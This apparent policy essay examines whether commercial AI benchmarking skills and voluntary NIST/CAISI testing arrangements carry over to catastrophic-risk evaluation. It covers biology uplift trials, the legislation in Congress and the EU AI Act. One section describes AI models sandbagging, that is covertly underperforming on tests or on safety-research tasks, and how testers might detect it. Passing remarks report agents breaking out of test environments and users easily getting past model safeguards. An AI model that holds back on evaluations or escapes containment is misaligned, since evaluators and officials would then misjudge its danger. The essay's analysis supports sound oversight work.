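An experiment in biology suggests that this practice is quite valuable. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biology experience eight sets of hard questions and computer tasks relevant to biological security. The longest tasks took up to 13 hours. Some participants could consult several large language models (LLMs), while the others had only the internet. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also scored higher than experts on three of the four task sets for which expert scores existed. The experts had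 no AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

The models working alone often scored higher still. For most of the task sets, their scores came from the standard multiple-choice routine in Inspect, the open-source harness that CAISI also uses, with no worked examples in the prompt. So an ordinary benchmark run often showed more of what the models could do than people's hours of conversation with them did.

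A risk tester also has to ask what an attacker could get out of the model, now and later. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that people often confuse how well people use AI for a task today with how well they will use it after a few years of practice. Another said that a complete novice may show almost no uplift but might succeed after six months of learning to use AI. Later performance matters more if a model stays in use for years or if anyone can download it, but nobody can measure it directly. The gap between the model's own score and the assisted novice's score roughly indicates how much users could improve, but not how fast they will.

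A product tester can treat a model's safeguards as part of the product, but a risk tester needs results both with and without them. In the computer-based study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

### Experiments on people

An uplift study tests directly whether AI helps someone do a harmful task, or a safe task that resembles it. The largest public one on laboratory work took place between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups had the internet, and one also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Participants worked alone for eight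 weeks in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus. They received safety training but no protocols, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The confidence interval is wide, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

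A narrower range would need more people. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from $p_0$ to $p_1$, using a one-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.645+0.84)^2\,\big[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\big]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

participants. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI and a model doubles that to 13.2%, $n$ is about 250, which is more than three times the size of the groups in this trial. A model that doubled the number of successful novices would probably have gone unnoticed.

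The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions, so even at its actual size, full attendance would have taken almost 24,000 hours of participants' time. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, that is about $480,000 before the costs of the laboratory, materials and staff. By comparison, a benchmarker can usually rerun a whole test on a new model within days.

Paskov and colleagues found the same difficulty across the field. Each run of an uplift study needs new participants, so researchers can't simply rerun it like a benchmark when the next model comes out. The 16 studies that Paskov's team discussed with interviewees had from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110, and only three had more than 1,000. Seven aimed at least partly to assess worst-case misuse. All but one were randomized trials.

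An experienced benchmarker already knows much of the statistics needed for dangerous-capability assessment. For example, the computer-based biology study analysed what people wrote using mixed models, which CAISI's staff recommend for benchmarks. Benchmarkers also know to record model versions and to decide on the analysis before seeing the results. They usually lack experience with human participants, who can talk to each other, get bored, drop out or cheat.

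Most of the practitioners' advice addresses these problems. Before a study starts, they suggest asking subject experts whether the tasks represent the real activity well, and writing down what each possible result would imply. They also recommend stating exactly what the comparison group can use, since "internet only" means little now that search engines supply AI answers. For this reason, participants without models in the computer-based study had to switch to a plain web search.

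Differences in participants' skill at using AI can also distort the result. Researchers can measure that skill when they recruit, spread skilled users evenly between the groups, or train everyone. In the laboratory trial, everyone had four hours of training in using LLMs before random assignment.

To prevent cheating, the practitioners recommend restricted laptops, separate schedules for the two groups, and an amnesty at the end for people who admit to breaking the rules. Hong and colleagues supplied laptops with AI services blocked, but four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported occasional use of AI. Excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

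Researchers also need the model to stay the same. One practitioner noticed that a public model started refusing more requests after an update, and had no way to go back to the earlier version. A developer can solve this by guaranteeing access to a fixed version for the length of the study.

Some commercial work does train these skills. A trial of whether AI makes programmers faster has the same design as a trial of whether it helps novices in a laboratory, and the practitioners interviewed included people who had studied education and labour. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a productivity trial in early 2025, which found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers by about 20%, and began a second trial that August. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that the new data were unreliable, mainly because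 more programmers refused to take part if they had to do some work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also changed who took part. The researchers could also no longer measure working time well when one person ran several AI agents at once.

Researchers are finding it harder to recruit a comparison group for commercial trials, and they will presumably have the same difficulty in security trials for the same reason. Anyone planning a misuse trial could learn from the commercial trials at no risk to the public. But while researchers running a productivity trial can hire the programmers they want to study, those running a misuse trial can't hire terrorists, so they have to use students or professionals and guess how terrorists' motivation differs.

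### Knowing the subject, and who does

Subject knowledge can change the result of a study even after all the data have been collected. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND re-examined the records of the laboratory trial. In one task, participants first chose materials and a method, which they could do at a computer, and then worked by hand. Of the 60 people with access to models who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as choosing correctly. Only 12 of them completed the task, so the main obstacle seemed to be inexperience with manual lab work.

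The laboratory notebooks showed that many participants had requested several materials, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong materials and another four used the wrong method, leaving 29 who could have succeeded. Among those 29, the success rate for the work by hand was 41%, compared with 21% in the original count.

The reason novices fail matters to officials because better models will fix bad advice but will help only slowly with clumsy hands. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that 2025 models made. A benchmarker could have written the original scoring rule and applied it without error, but would probably not have known to look in the notebooks. Subject knowledge doesn't guarantee the right answer the first time either, since the original team was running a biology laboratory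 and still didn't get it.

Experts are also necessary for writing the questions. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, set out a simple model of why this becomes expensive. A question of difficulty $\theta$ helps to distinguish the best AI systems, whose ability is $c$, by an amount

$$d = \phi(\theta - c)\,(1-z),$$

where $\phi$ is highest when difficulty and ability match, and $z$ is the extent to which developers or their models have been able to prepare for the question. As $c$ rises, old questions become too easy and the replacements have to be harder. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing a question rises faster and faster with its difficulty, because fewer and fewer people can write it.

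This applies fully to tests that rank the leading models. It applies less to tests of whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, because the threshold depends on the task an attacker faces and doesn't change when models improve. Once every leading model passes such a test, though, the test can't show that any of them is below the threshold, and the tester needs a test closer to the real activity. In biology, that often means another experiment with people.

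Governments so far seem to borrow this expertise rather than train staff in it. CAISI draws on TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a taskforce it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced the group in November 2024. The taskforce's first members included the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories. Members contribute subject expertise, equipment and staff time to joint tests in areas from nuclear security to critical infrastructure. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

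Several of these agencies do classified work and already employ people with security clearances, a requirement commercial testers seldom face. The announcement doesn't give the number of people each agency lends, their pay or their clearances, so it is weak evidence of how much testing the taskforce could do in an emergency. The government created the taskforce when CAISI was still a safety institute, so its existence can't be credited to commercial measurement.

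Few people run uplift studies, and most of them work outside government. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 experts and interviewed 16. Seven of them worked at independent research institutes, six at universities, and one each at a government institution, an AI company and another kind of organisation. Seven had doctorates, and ten had worked on only one uplift study. Twelve of the 16 studies had subject experts on the team, and eight had social scientists. AI companies were reluctant to take part, so the sample may underrepresent their staff.

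Commercial firms do some dangerous-capability assessment with partners. The computer-based biology study had 19 authors. Eight did the work at Scale AI, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers, seven came from SecureBio, and four were at universities. Scale AI has since worked with CAISI on a chemistry test called DualChem, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes as an aid for government agencies judging how risky a model is in chemistry. These projects are among the better evidence for transfer because a firm with commercial evaluation skills moved into risk testing, though it worked with biosecurity specialists on at least the biology project.

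### When a model holds back

Risk testers have to watch for scores that are too low, as well as the inflated scores that benchmarkers usually watch for. A model might sandbag, or perform below its ability on a test, because it recognises the test or objects to the task.

Testers can check whether a model covertly underperforms by describing the same work to it in two ways. In a made-up example, a model completes 10% of the graded items on coding tasks presented as safety research, and 16% on matched tasks presented as research on making AI more capable. Its output contains no mention that its work is worse in the first case.

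Such a gap would show that the description affects how well the model does on coding tasks, but not that the model sandbags on tests of weapons knowledge. But if the model held back because it objected to the work, it could easily have similar objections to a test that asks for help with an attack. A well-meaning model might then mislead the tester, and an official would read its low score as a sign of safety.

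The benchmarker's statistical methods can detect a gap like this. By the sample-size formula above, telling 10% from 16% takes about 385 independent items per description. That is a modest number for an AI test, whereas 250 people per group is a lot for a laboratory trial. But commercial testing gives the benchmarker no reason to make the comparison, because nobody there expects the model to do worse because of how the tester describes the job.

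The comparison can also miss a model that recognises both versions as tests and holds back equally in both, because the tester sees no gap. More elicitation may help, since a model that does much better after a small amount of extra training probably already had the ability. But a tester who finds no such jump still can't be sure that the model lacks it.

Reading the records of test runs is another skill that carries over in part. CAISI uses AI models to review these records. According to NIST, the models did best when staff gave them concrete examples of behaviour to look for and behaviour to ignore, with a separate list for each benchmark. Human reviewers still check what the models flag. This works well for known tricks, such as looking up the answers. Covert underperformance is harder to detect because the tester may have no confirmed examples to supply, and a deliberate error can look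 just like an honest mistake.

### Why related experience may still help

The best theoretical case for transfer comes from business research. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal asked why firms pay for research when they could copy other people's. They answered that research not only produces inventions but also makes the firm better at recognising, absorbing and using what others have discovered. This ability, which they called absorptive capacity, depends mostly on prior related knowledge. They also argued that a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may later fail to see the value of new work in it, and so never catch up.

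This would make a team of benchmarkers useful to a government even before the team can test for catastrophic risk. It can recognize that an uplift study's result of 5.2% against 6.6% leaves much uncertain. It can also tell a careful contractor from a careless one and knows what to ask a developer for, whereas a ministry with no technical staff has to trust what others tell it.

How far absorptive capacity supports transfer depends on what counts as related knowledge. Statistics is closely related to trial design, but hardly at all to virology. Cohen and Levinthal were writing about firms that wanted to profit from outside knowledge, so applying their argument to public agencies is an analogy. Even if the analogy holds, it favours direct spending on risk testing at least as much as spending on commercial measurement, because experience of risk testing is more closely related to the task than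 any commercial work is. Absorptive capacity therefore supports the claim that commercial measurement shortens the time to a working programme, but not the claim that it is as good as funding risk testing directly.

According to NIST's announcement, CAISI released its first draft guidance on uplift studies, SP 2400-801, on 24 November 2026, months after its draft on automated benchmarks. The theory would predict this order, but the evidence is suggestive at most, because benchmarks are easier to write guidance about and CAISI had by November worked with the taskforce's specialists for two years.

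Another argument for transfer is that dangerous ability may rise and fall with general ability, in which case commercial scores would already contain much of the information. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) tested a similar idea. It combined each model's results on ordinary benchmarks into one score for general capability, and found that results on many safety benchmarks closely followed that score. Ren and colleagues meant this as a warning, since a company could present ordinary progress as progress on safety. The same pattern is useful to testers of dangerous capabilities, because it means that a jump in general ability is a reason to look for a jump in dangerous ability.

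Those models date from 2024, and later work has shown some limits. Hong and colleagues chose models with strong results on biology benchmarks for their laboratory trial, but the models didn't measurably help novices to finish. A correlation between benchmarks therefore doesn't necessarily extend to what people can do with a model's help. The correlation would also break down if a model held back on dangerous tasks, because its score on them would stay low while its general ability rose. CAISI also measures cyber ability on a separate scale, which would serve little purpose if overall ability predicted cyber ability perfectly.

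So commercial scores can tell a government when to run a dangerous-capability evaluation. They are a poor substitute for running it.

### A judgement on each skill

| Skill | How much transfers | Where a government could get the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Most of it | Access to models without safeguards, and people who know how attackers work |
| Uplift studies | The statistics and record-keeping, but not the handling of participants | Social scientists, with productivity trials as practice |
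| Detecting a model that holds back | The analysis, but not the habit of suspecting a low score | Matched tests under different descriptions, and developers' knowledge of how they trained the model |
| Threat modelling | Little beyond the discipline of defining what to measure | Intelligence, police and public-health staff |
| Subject knowledge | Almost none, except in software security | National laboratories, security agencies and specialist non-profits |

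Software security is an exception in the last row because the commercial and dangerous skills overlap. People who test a model's programming ability can already read code, and many companies employ specialists who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses. Commercial work offers no comparable way to learn how to judge a model's help with a biological weapon.

The objection is therefore right about threat modelling and most subject knowledge, but too strong about elicitation and uplift studies. A good statistician could probably learn to run a trial with human participants in about a year. A virologist trains for much longer and may then have to wait for a security clearance. A government that relies on commercial measurement for its testers therefore has to arrange for subject experts separately, well before it needs them.

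## Does voluntary measurement work lead to legal authority?

Test tools and experts are of little use to a government that can't get a model to test, or can't act on an alarming result. Both problems concern legal authority, which for AI testing divides into four powers:

- spending public money on testing
- receiving a model by agreement with its developer
- compelling a developer to provide a model, or records about it
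- blocking a model's release or attaching conditions to it

Commercial measurement needs only money and agreements, but a catastrophic-risk tester may also need a model from a developer that refuses to provide it. For commercial measurement to lead to legal authority, that money and those agreements would have to lead to the power to compel access to models and control their release.

### What NIST's statutes allow

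NIST's founding statute dates from 1901, when Congress created the agency as the National Bureau of Standards. The current version lets NIST develop measurement methods, help industry, coordinate federal agencies' use of private standards, and sign contracts and research agreements. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 added a section under which NIST supports research and standards for trustworthy AI. It also required NIST to write a voluntary risk management framework within two years. These statutes let NIST spend money on testing and receive models by agreement, but neither lets it demand a model or delay a release.

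CAISI relies on these general powers. When a draft bill to authorize the centre appeared in June 2026, FedScoop reported that Congress had never formally done so. Congress did give it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But without a law establishing the centre, a commerce secretary can reorganize it far more easily.

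Federal laboratories often do joint work under cooperative research and development agreements, which Congress introduced in 1986 to move technology from the laboratories to companies. Each side contributes staff, equipment, data or other resources. The partner may also pay the laboratory, but the laboratory may not pay the partner. The agreement specifies who will own any inventions. The laboratory must keep the partner's trade secrets confidential, and it can withhold commercially sensitive results of the joint work for up to five years. NIST's agreement with OpenMined is of this type.

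These terms suit measurement well because a company can share something valuable without its competitors seeing it. But the agreement binds only the parties that sign it and covers only the work it describes. Either party can normally leave after giving notice.

Voluntary agreements can still give testers substantial access. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently gave it versions with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements support testing in classified environments. A power to compel access might add little when a developer is willing, but CAISI currently has no legal remedy if one refuses.

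NIST can compel people to provide evidence in one unrelated field, investigating building failures. The first investigators of the World Trade Center collapse had trouble getting building plans, and scrapyards recycled much of the steel before anyone could examine it. Congress responded with the National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002, which lets NIST enter the site of a deadly building failure, inspect records and subpoena evidence, though NIST still can't order anyone to change a building.

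This is a good precedent for giving a measurement agency compulsory access without making it a regulator. Congress presumably chose NIST partly because of its experience with fires and structures. But Congress acted only after thousands of people had died, and it had to pass a new statute. If Congress granted a power to inspect AI models in the same way, the power would come too late to help prevent the catastrophe that prompted it.

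The federal government has also compelled some information about AI tests, but under a defence law rather than NIST's measurement powers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers of the largest models report the results of their safety tests. This duty covered the test results, not the models themselves. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) records that the order ended in January 2025 and that the US has no comprehensive federal AI statute.

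### How voluntary standards become binding

The most direct route from voluntary measurement to legal authority is government purchasing. In June 2015 NIST published SP 800-171, a set of security requirements for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. The Defense Department's contract rules then gave suppliers until the end of 2017 to meet them. Suppliers mostly attested to their own compliance, and the department only began phasing a formal assessment scheme into its contracts in November 2025. A company can avoid such terms by not doing business with the government.

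Legislators can also refer to a voluntary standard in a later law. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if they follow a recognized security framework, such as NIST's. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to companies that discover their own violations while following NIST's guidance on AI risk. Neither law requires companies to follow the guidance.

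Finally, a president can order federal agencies to use a standard. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework took this route:

- **February 2013.** A bill on the security of power grids and other critical infrastructure had failed in the Senate the year before. President Obama ordered NIST to lead the writing of a voluntary framework instead.
- **February 2014.** NIST published it. The framework helps an organization identify what it must protect, prevent and detect attacks, respond to them and recover.
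- **December 2014.** Congress wrote this work into NIST's organic act and kept it voluntary. It also barred federal, state and local agencies from regulating a company with information the company had given NIST for the purpose.
- **May 2017.** President Trump's Executive Order 13800 required the head of every federal agency to use the framework, and to report within 90 days on how the agency was managing its risks.

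The voluntary framework became mandatory for federal agencies 39 months after publication, which is fast for government. But the order bound only those agencies, which the president already directs and which the law had required to follow NIST's security standards since long before 2017. It did not require the companies that run most power grids to use the framework, and it gave NIST no right to inspect anybody's systems. The framework was also a security project from the start, so it is weak evidence about measurement that governments fund for commercial reasons.

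In all these cases, the standard became binding because a customer, a legislature or a head of government already had power over the people it would bind. The measurement agency supplied a text that the holder of that power could adopt quickly. Having a text ready saves time, perhaps years, but doesn't give anyone the power to make it binding.

CAISI's procurement agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), signed on 18 March 2026, is a partial test of the purchasing route for AI. CAISI will help evaluate models for USAi, a platform on which agencies try out and use AI tools, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). The two bodies plan guidelines for assessing systems before deployment and tools for measuring them afterwards. CAISI will choose and interpret benchmarks and carry out hands-on tests, according to MeriTalk's *GSA, NIST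 Launch AI Evaluation Standards Partnership*.

The purpose is mainly commercial in the sense used here, since GSA wants agencies to adopt AI faster and more securely. The announcement does not require a model to pass a test before an agency can buy it. The government could probably add that requirement without a new statute, because the White House budget office already directs how agencies buy AI. One example is an April 2025 memorandum that GAO, Congress's audit office, describes in a report on federal AI purchases. President Trump's June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity likewise kept reviews voluntary for firms while calling for binding directives to agencies, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

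A purchasing condition would give catastrophic-risk testers leverage over companies that want federal contracts, which probably include most of the leading American developers. It would not affect a foreign company that publishes its model's weights. It would also miss a model that a developer uses only internally, which could be the most capable model in existence.

### Two separate powers in the European Union

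The EU's AI Act contains both kinds of testing. It extends ordinary product certification to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by requiring a conformity assessment. In most cases the provider checks its own system against the Act's requirements, but some biometric systems and regulated products, such as many medical devices, need an outside assessor. If a provider follows the official European standards, its system is presumed to comply.

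General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under different articles. The European Commission can evaluate such a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to the model, including its source code. It can also require the provider to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that refuses to give access or carry out these measures risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

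The two parts progressed at different speeds in 2026. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. The European standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline for the technical standards, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, largely because companies would have had duties but no standards for meeting them. Regulation 2026/1744 then moved the start dates to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in those products.

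The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Act let the Commission begin enforcing them a year later. Providers can show compliance through a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted in about ten months. The code is less precise than a technical standard, but it was ready when the duties took effect.

The legislative history suggests that the power to evaluate models mostly did not grow out of product certification. The Commission's 2021 proposal included conformity assessment but no special duties for general-purpose models. Member governments and the European Parliament added those duties during the negotiations, with much more urgency after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They put the duties in separate articles and gave enforcement to the Commission, whereas national authorities supervise most high-risk systems.

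The product-safety bill helped because it was already moving through the EU's institutions, so legislators could add the new powers to it. A new bill might have taken years longer. But experience of testing products can't explain the new powers, because legislators added them before anyone had carried out a conformity assessment under the Act.

The delay does support the argument in another way. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that the EU's system needs finished technical standards and capable institutions as well as legal force. If a legislature grants authority before anyone knows how to measure compliance, that authority may go unused. Early measurement work makes later authority usable, even if it doesn't lead legislatures to grant it.

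Institutions alone don't seem to be enough either. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information through August 2026. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organization, but weaker in technical evaluation and in verifying compliance. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The weaker areas may simply take longer to build, but an assessment at a single date can't show how they develop.

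### What the bills in Congress would grant

In 2026 members of Congress proposed very different amounts of authority. The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) would change CAISI's powers least, establishing the centre in law under a new name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would authorize $20 million a year, twice CAISI's maximum funding for fiscal 2026, and let the commerce secretary hire up to 15 technical experts at salaries up to the vice president's. Developers could volunteer their models for classified or unclassified tests of cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The section would expire after five years.

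The same text rules out any regulatory, rule-making or enforcement authority for the centre's director. It also repeats the bargain that Congress made for the Cybersecurity Framework. If a developer gave the centre information, no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the developer's related activities. A company could argue that this covers whatever the centre learned by testing a model the company had supplied. If that argument succeeded, a test showing that the model could help someone build a weapon might not be usable as grounds for an order against the company.

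This clause is the most serious legal difficulty for the transfer argument. Companies share more when they know nobody will use the information against them, so the clause probably improves voluntary measurement. But it does so by separating measurement from enforcement. A later Congress could repeal the clause, though companies might then share less.

Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell's bill, S. 3952, would also establish CAISI in law and have it develop voluntary testing standards. Neither S. 3952 nor H.R. 9363 would let the government compel access to a model or block one.

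House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan came closer to giving CAISI, a commercial and technical testing body, power over compulsory audits. Their June 2026 discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have authorized $100 million a year for the centre. It would also have required CAISI to certify private "independent verification organizations" to audit large developers, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Those developers would have had to hire one of these organizations.

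In July they introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, which no longer includes CAISI and gives most of the work to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates this official's office in a single line of its definitions, with no authorized budget or special hiring powers. The new office would have 180 days to write several sets of regulations. The June draft would have given much of this work to CAISI, which already had staff.

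The FRONTIER Act would still grant far more power than H.R. 9363. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier could see the developer's unredacted records at any time and would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk by harms such as 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident, or $1 billion in property damage in one incident.

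The commerce secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable on fresh findings. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. The secretary would need reliable measurements there, because the company's lawyers would attack any test with a weak design or an unrealistic margin of error. The bill creates a need for the kind of work CAISI does but gives CAISI no role in it.

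Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing in 2025, before the FRONTIER Act existed. Their bill, S. 2938, would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a federal evaluation programme and bar them from deploying a system unless they did. It would place the programme in the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, rather than in NIST. In September 2026 the senators pressed for a vote, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

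Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill that month. The bill would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block some unsafe models, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A company could challenge a block in federal court. The negotiators had published no text, and who would run the tests was still in dispute.

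| Proposal | Access to models or records | Power over release | Main body responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | By agreement | None | Centre in NIST |
| S. 3952 | Voluntary | None | CAISI |
| FRONTIER Act | Compulsory access to records for private verifiers, at the largest developers | Temporary emergency orders | Commerce Department, through a new office |
| S. 2938 | Compulsory | No deployment without taking part | Energy Department |
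| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Undecided | Government could block some models | Undecided |
| Cantwell framework | Required testing | Enforcement undecided | NIST for standards; government and outside bodies for tests |

The last row is the best American evidence that voluntary work can lead to stronger measures. Cantwell had co-sponsored the voluntary S. 3952. In October 2026 she published principles under which NIST would set standards covering catastrophic risks, and government and outside testers would continuously check models against them. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes a committee aide who would want national security experts for weapons tests and sees a role for outside testers in detecting deceptive agents. NIST's record in voluntary standards may well be why she chose it to write the compulsory ones. The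 more immediate cause of the change from voluntary to compulsory was a series of incidents that summer and autumn in which AI agents broke out of their test environments.

Congress found the voluntary version much easier to support. The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 unanimously on 25 June, a week after its introduction, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) and Roll Call. The FRONTIER Act went to committee on 23 July and was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

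Easy voluntary measures may reduce the pressure on Congress to pass binding ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September that voluntary agreements had made some progress but would keep falling short without binding federal standards. They asked for mandatory, independent audits. The letter shows that voluntary access had not satisfied these groups, but not whether it had satisfied enough legislators to stall a stronger bill. Any of these bills that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

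## Can a commercial testing institution be turned to testing for harm?

A government with a law, a team and good software can still struggle to test anything, because testing also requires companies to hand over their products and everyone else to believe the results. An established testing institution makes both easier. It has standing agreements, so nobody has to negotiate terms for each new study. Companies have trusted it with secrets before. It also has a reputation for treating competitors alike and routines for settling disputes about scores.

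NIST's long-running tests of face recognition software have all of these. Developers submit their software for NIST to run without looking inside it, and they allow NIST to publish the results. NIST keeps the test photographs private. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of NIST slides, describes the tests as free, fair and open to developers worldwide, and as neither certification nor procurement, so NIST has no pass mark to defend or contract to award. NIST defines its error rates according to an international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-1, which leaves developers little room to dispute the method if they are unhappy with their results.

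### Institutional conversion

Political scientists have studied how existing institutions come to serve new purposes. *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen, 2010) distinguishes four kinds of change. In displacement, new rules replace the old ones. In layering, people add new rules alongside the old ones. In drift, the rules stay the same, but their effect changes because the world around them has changed. In conversion, the rules also stay formally the same, but people deliberately use them for new goals. One of the paper's examples is the YMCA, whose leaders gradually turned a mainly religious association into a broader community organisation.

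Mahoney and Thelen expect conversion when the people who apply the rules have a lot of discretion and defenders of the old purpose have few ways to block a change. If the defenders can block it, layering or drift is more likely.

Their most encouraging example for the transfer argument is the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Congress deliberately made it weak in 1964, but it gained power without waiting for a stronger statute. Its officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, the courts read the law broadly, and the result was one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. But the courts had a law against discrimination to interpret, whereas NIST's statutes don't prohibit AI developers from doing anything. Converting NIST to test for harm could give it a new subject to measure, but probably not the power to compel developers to act.

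Conversion can also work against an institution's original aim. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) gives the example of the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, which Congress passed to break up business trusts. Companies persuaded federal courts that union organising was also "in restraint of trade", and used the Act against unions. A safety tester could likewise become mainly a promoter of industry, and the 2025 changes to CAISI's mandate moved it partly in that direction. The political scientist Giovanni Capoccia adds that those who run an institution can sometimes channel, delay or prevent gradual change, for example when they control the timing of reform.

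### From ranking vendors to measuring bias

NIST's face recognition programme began as a comparison of products. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2000* reports that face recognition was mostly limited to laboratory prototypes until 1997, but that companies were selling it by 2000. That year's test ran five vendors' systems on one standard set of images and examined how well products worked for controlling access. Ten firms took part in 2002, when the test drew 121,589 images of 37,437 people from real government operations. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2006* describes testing on sequestered data, which developers had not seen.

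The programme was commercial in that it showed buyers which product worked best. But many of those buyers were police, border and defence agencies, and the Defense Department's counterdrug technology office helped run the 2002 test. So even this favourable case had some security funding and security purposes from early on.

Outside criticism prompted NIST's study of bias in face recognition. Researchers at Georgetown University had warned about biased face recognition in policing, and the Gender Shades project had found bias in software that guesses a person's gender. NIST published its study, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (NISTIR 8280), in December 2019. In it, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) point out that guessing someone's gender from one photograph is a different task from recognition, in which software compares two photographs and judges whether they show the same person.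 Earlier studies of bias in recognition, including NIST's own, had used smaller sets of photographs, and none had covered software that searches a whole collection for one face.

They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from four government collections: American mugshots, photographs from applications for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and pictures of travellers at the border. The first three were mostly good portraits, but the border pictures were poorer because officers had little time to take them.

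A recognition algorithm turns each of two photographs into a list of numbers and compares the lists to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system declares a match. A false positive is a match between pictures of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two pictures of the same person. Grother and colleagues measured the rates of both errors for each group at one fixed threshold per algorithm, because real systems normally use one threshold for everybody. Many earlier studies had adjusted the threshold for each group until the false positive rates were equal, which hides any difference in false positives.

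False positives were the larger problem. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often differed by less than a factor of 3. In the application photographs, false positives were most common among people from East Africa, West Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that the choice of training photographs matters. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men, and rates were also higher for children and the elderly.

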